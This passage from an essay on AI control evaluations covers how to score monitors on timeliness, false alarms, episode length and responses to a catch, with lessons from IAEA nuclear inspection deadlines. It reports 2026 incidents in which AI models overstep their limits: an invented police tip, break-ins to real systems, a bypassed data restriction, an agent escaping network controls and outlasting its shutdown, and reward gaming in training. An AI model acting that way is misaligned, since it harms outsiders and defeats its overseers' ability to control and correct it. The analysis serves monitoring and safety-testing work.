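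Some acts do both kinds of damage. If an act does D units of damage at the outset and one more at each of T steps, X costs 0.2 × (D + T) and Y costs D + 20. These are equal when

T = 4D + 100.

With D = 100, X is better for acts that last up to 500 steps, and Y is better for longer ones. A manager who can't estimate the damage exactly may still be able to tell whether the acts the company faces would last more than 500 steps.

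The table leaves out false alarms, which can outweigh the harm. If one task in 10,000 is harmful and X wrongly stops one harmless task in 50, it interrupts about 200 harmless tasks for each harmful one. If each interruption counts as one unit of loss, false alarms add about 200 units to X's loss in every row.

The table also assumes that an alarm stops the agent immediately. If the employees need ten steps to react, X's loss in the first row rises to 28 and Y's to 30, which hardly matters. In the last row, a one-step delay raises X's loss from 20 to 100, because the damage is complete before anyone can act. X is better than Y against this kind of harm only if its alarm blocks the action automatically.

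### From the damage to the rules

When a company can undo a harm, detecting it late mostly means losing more work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes such a case from February, when the company saw signs that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was learning to game its rewards. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a saved copy that predated the behaviour. Each further day of delay would have wasted roughly another day of training, so a rule that reduces credit for detection by the same amount each day would suit this kind of harm, as long as the developer keeps old copies.

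How to score repeated attempts depends on whether a single failure is enough to cause serious harm. The average loss is the useful score for a customer-service agent that wrongly grants a $50 refund in 1 per cent of 10,000 chats, which costs the company $5,000. Cutting the error rate to 0.1 per cent would save $4,500, but the chance of at least one wrong refund would stay at practically 100 per cent. For a server agent that leaks the customer database in one task out of 10,000, the useful score is the chance of at least one leak, which is 63 per cent over 10,000 tasks even though the average rate of 0.01 per cent sounds negligible.

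When an agent can try again, the damage depends on how the company responds to a catch. Suppose an agent makes 20 attempts, each of which would do 100 units of lasting damage at its first step, and the attempts are far enough apart for Y to catch each one before the next. If the company only blocks what it catches, the expected damage is 400 units with X and 2,000 with Y. If it withdraws the agent at the first catch, the expected damage falls to 25 units with X and 100 with Y.

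The figure of 25 depends on X's misses being independent. If X has a blind spot, so that it always misses the methods of one agent in five and always catches the others, withdrawal doesn't help. The agents it catches do no damage and the one it misses makes all 20 attempts, so the average damage is 400 units under either response. An evaluator can look for a blind spot by having the same red team attack repeatedly and checking whether the misses cluster.

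An episode should then last as long as the agent would work before a review that could find what the monitor missed. If employees read the complete log every 100 steps, a harm that X misses lasts at most 100 steps instead of 1,000, and X's figure in the second row falls from 200 to no more than 20. The shorter episode is justified only if the employees would recognise the harm in the log. If they rely on the same detector, the review will repeat the detector's mistakes, and the episode should continue past it.

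### How nuclear inspectors set a deadline

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that states do not divert material to weapons. Diverted plutonium does its worst damage only after it has been made into a bomb, so the agency starts from the conversion time, which is how long that work would take. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's glossary definition, which sets the detection time approximately equal to the conversion time. Discovering a diversion after two weeks may be soon enough if conversion takes months, but too late if it takes days.

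A company also needs time to respond, so its deadline should be a little earlier:

latest useful alarm = time until the damage is done − time needed to respond.

Suppose the server agent steals a file of encrypted passwords. If a thief needs three days to crack them and the company needs one day to replace them all, an alarm within two days is soon enough, even though the theft took less than a second. If the file contains readable medical records, the company has to prevent the file from being copied.

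The IAEA is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that the state already has all the facilities for the conversion, has practised with dummy components, and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. An evaluator who followed this example would assume that the password thief already has powerful computers set up.

The agency accepts longer detection times for states where it continues to conclude that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity. Such a state would presumably have to build hidden facilities before it could make a weapon. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be evidence that it lacks the means to complete the harm, such as a connection to the outside world. A long record of good behaviour would be weaker evidence, because a malicious agent might be waiting for an opportunity. Even evidence about means goes out of date. In September 2026, OpenAI learned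 that one of its agents could reach the internet, though the company had based its safety plans on the assumption that the agent could not.

The IAEA's deadline serves one of two goals in its annual evaluation, according to FDD (2017), a US policy institute. This timeliness goal covers abrupt diversions. The quantity goal, which the agency gives more weight in practice, covers whether a significant amount of material has gone missing over a whole accounting period, usually a year. The server company also faces both fast and slow theft. An agent that leaked ten records a day would never set off an alarm designed for bulk copying, but it would leak 3,650 in a year. One score could cover fast thefts and another the year's total.

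*The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989) describes disagreement among specialists over how to define timeliness, how much of it inspectors need, and whether to put more effort into speed or sensitivity. The last question is essentially the choice between X and Y. By then, many governments had come to care more about assurance that nothing was missing than about deterring theft through the risk of early detection, which is a reason to prefer Y.

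The IAEA (2022) says its *Safeguards Glossary* has no legal status, so the definitions are guidance and don't settle disputes. Critics also doubt that inspectors can meet the deadlines at all the sites they cover. That doesn't justify longer deadlines, because slow inspections don't make a bomb harder to build. A test of AI monitors should likewise keep the deadline that the harm requires, even if every available monitor misses it.

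### Three assumptions and the incidents of 2026

Events in 2026 gave mixed support to the assumption that a company will notice a serious incident quickly. They gave little support to the assumptions that the company will then find out why the AI system acted as it did and withdraw the system.

On July 18, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder during an automated test that had it think up and carry out tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes this and other cases, including some in which Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server or bypassed a restriction to reach paid data. The company judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

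Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). That was 72 days after the model sent it. The police heard about the tip nine days after Anthropic found it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found their website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it.

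The detection came much too late. A false lead does its damage when a detective acts on it, which could be within days. A spam filter unrelated to Anthropic's monitoring prevented that. The tip was a silent failure until the company found it, but the blue team would still have won under a test that counted only completed harm, or one that gave full credit for a catch at any time. It would have lost under a test with a one-week deadline.

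The model's intent remains unclear. Anthropic had told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model may therefore have thought it was allowed to submit the form, though that doesn't explain why it claimed to have seen someone. Anthropic says that most of the cases show "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. This describes the models' behavior more than it explains it, and it seems a poor fit here because the form worked normally.

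Anthropic did not withdraw Haiku 4.5, which was still on sale in mid-October. It cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour, and began to change its training.

Another case took even longer to find. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a fourth incident from January. The company found it in August, at least six months after it happened.

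Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Flagging one transcript in 52 is acceptable in a search of old records, but stopping one task in 52 might be intolerable in live monitoring, which is one place where a detector like Y has an advantage.

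Before the incidents, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the tests had finished. If four transcripts are bad and a company reads one transcript in ten, it will miss all four 66 per cent of the time (0.9^4), even if it recognises every bad one it reads. A company that samples its agent's work should therefore not end the test episode at each review, because its reviewers would not read most of the harmful acts.

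At the end of August, Anthropic's preliminary view was that its models had explained away evidence that the internet was real and had pursued a narrow task recklessly. Anthropic had not yet determined whether they knowingly ignored the warning signs. In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real website, which made an honest mistake more likely.

Anthropic could act without that answer. It paused hacking tests that outside groups ran on its unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and then resumed both with new safeguards. One safeguard is a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company had mainly relied on late review of these tests, and it now also has a detector that works like X.

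### Thirty-five seconds from what?

On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web got through a gap in the company's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system flagged the breach in 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). An evaluator would record a delay of 15 minutes if the rules measured the time to the alarm, or 165 minutes if they measured the time until the model stopped.

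Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI blamed a gap in its network controls. The gap explains how the agent got out, but not why it tried. The agent had a search task, so it may simply have been looking for an answer.

OpenAI stopped the run and then paused training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models. The pause lasted until October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November. It was broader than the company's response to an incident in July, when its models broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. After that incident, OpenAI paused parts of its training and continued smaller runs, but kept its largest planned runs on hold for longer, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

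OpenAI now has a central system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The models also stop if the system fails, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. Each time a job requests more output, the system checks whether the job still has permission to run. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026) attributes the delay of up to 35 seconds to a cache in this check, and says the system covers research jobs while OpenAI's public services have separate arrangements. A customer therefore can't assume that OpenAI would stop a misbehaving agent in ChatGPT within 35 seconds.

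Those 35 seconds are also counted from the halt order, which may come long after the harmful act. If September's alarm had led to an immediate order under the new system, the agent would have been online for 15 minutes and 35 seconds instead of two and three-quarter hours. Nearly all of that remaining time is detection delay, so making the halt instantaneous would shorten it by only 4 per cent.

For other harms, 35 seconds is a long time, because an agent that sends a command every two seconds could send 17 more after the halt order. Stopping the agent's output also may not stop a program it has already started, such as a copying job on the company's servers. An evaluator should therefore time the test from the start of the harm until the damage stops, and also report when the alarm and the halt order occurred.

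None of these responses matches a rule that retires the agent at the first catch. In most cases the company paused something, tried to fix the cause and resumed. This is easy to add to the race model. The catch rate stays at 4 per cent and the theft rate starts at 1 per cent, but the first catch leads to a fix that lowers the theft rate for the rest of the game. Later catches only block the action.

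| What follows from the first catch | No theft in 50 steps | No theft in 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Company removes the agent | 81.5% | 80.0% |
| Fix prevents nine-tenths of thefts | 79.1% | 66.8% |
| Fix prevents half of thefts | 70.0% | 32.6% |
| Company only blocks the action | 60.5% | 13.4% |

Over 50 steps, an excellent fix is almost as good as removing the agent. Over 200 steps it is clearly worse, and a mediocre fix leaves the records exposed in two games out of three. A company that plans to fix its agent and keep using it therefore has to measure how well the fix works by replaying the test with the fix in place, and it should give the red team a chance to adapt.

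### Rules for four deployments

The author chose the pairings in this table by judgement, not by experiment. The author assumed that the coding agent's changes wait for human review, the customer-service agent can grant only small refunds, the research agent works inside an AI developer, and the server administrator has lasting access to customer records.

| Deployment | Fitting rules | Reason |
|---|---|---|
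| Coding agent | Red wins if a harmful change reaches users. A catch earns full credit before release and none afterwards. Each episode runs from one release to the next. After a catch, the company fixes the code and checks the agent's earlier changes. | Before release, deleting the change undoes the harm. Afterwards, users may already have installed it. |
| Customer-service agent | The score is the average loss per 1,000 chats, including the cost of false alarms. Each episode runs until staff next check the refunds. After a catch, the company fixes the fault and the agent keeps working. | Losses are small and often recoverable, but many customers can repeat a trick that works. |
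| Internal research agent | Red wins if the agent reaches an outside system or falsifies results that someone relies on. Blue has to stop it before either happens. Each episode covers a whole project. A catch pauses all similar jobs until the developer has found and fixed the cause. | Copies of the agent can share a flaw, and a breach can harm outsiders who never agreed to the risk. |
| Server administrator | Red wins at the first completed leak. Blue earns credit for the records it saves, with later discoveries in a separate score. Each episode runs until the next full audit. A catch removes the agent until the company has investigated. | One leak is enough and the company can't take it back. The agent may have months in which to try. |

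Small changes in a deployment can move it to a different row. A coding agent that can run commands on live systems is more like the server administrator, because it can delete a database before anyone reviews its code. The customer-service agent needs a second score if it can see private information. A wrong refund only costs the company money, but the company can't take back a customer's address once the agent has read it to another customer, so the chance of even one such disclosure matters.

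The response in the research row, pausing all similar jobs, is expensive. OpenAI's September pause lasted about 11 days and covered its most capable models. A developer that wouldn't accept a pause like that should test the response it would actually choose, even if the safety score is lower. Similarly, the server company's choice between defenders A and B depends on whether its managers would really remove an agent they found useful.

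None of the four verdicts depends on what the agent intended. A single catch often has too low a likelihood ratio to establish intent, and each company can respond to the harm while it investigates. Intent should affect later decisions, such as whether the server agent ever gets its access back.

### The case for standard rules

Choosing rules for each deployment has drawbacks. If four companies test the same agent under four sets of rules, nobody can compare the scores, and a fifth company with a different deployment learns little from any of them. The freedom to choose also helps a company that wants a flattering result. It could call a harm reversible, pick a short episode, and promise to remove the agent if it is caught, with a plausible reason for each choice. Standard rules make this harder and let outsiders follow a developer's scores from year to year.

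METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that developers' policies share elements such as conditions for halting development and schedules for evaluations, but that each takes its own approach. OpenAI has called for compatible international approaches to measuring capabilities and deciding when development should slow or stop. A promise to stop when a risk becomes too high is hard to enforce if every developer can choose how to score that risk.

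Using one standard rule for every deployment would often lead to choosing the wrong system. A five-step deadline would rank detector X above detector Y even for harms that last 1,000 steps, where X lets through ten times as much damage. A rule of full credit would rank Y above X even for harms that are complete after the first step.

A better standard would specify what evaluators record and require everyone to report a few reference scores. These could include the share of harms caught by each step, the false-alarm rate, and the results of a short and a long episode, each with and without removal after a catch. A developer would also have to choose rules for its own deployment before the test and publish its score under them alongside the reference scores. If that score were much better than the reference scores, the developer would need to give a reason, such as hourly backups or a very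 fast shutdown. A customer or regulator could then ask to see the developer restore a backup or stop the agent.
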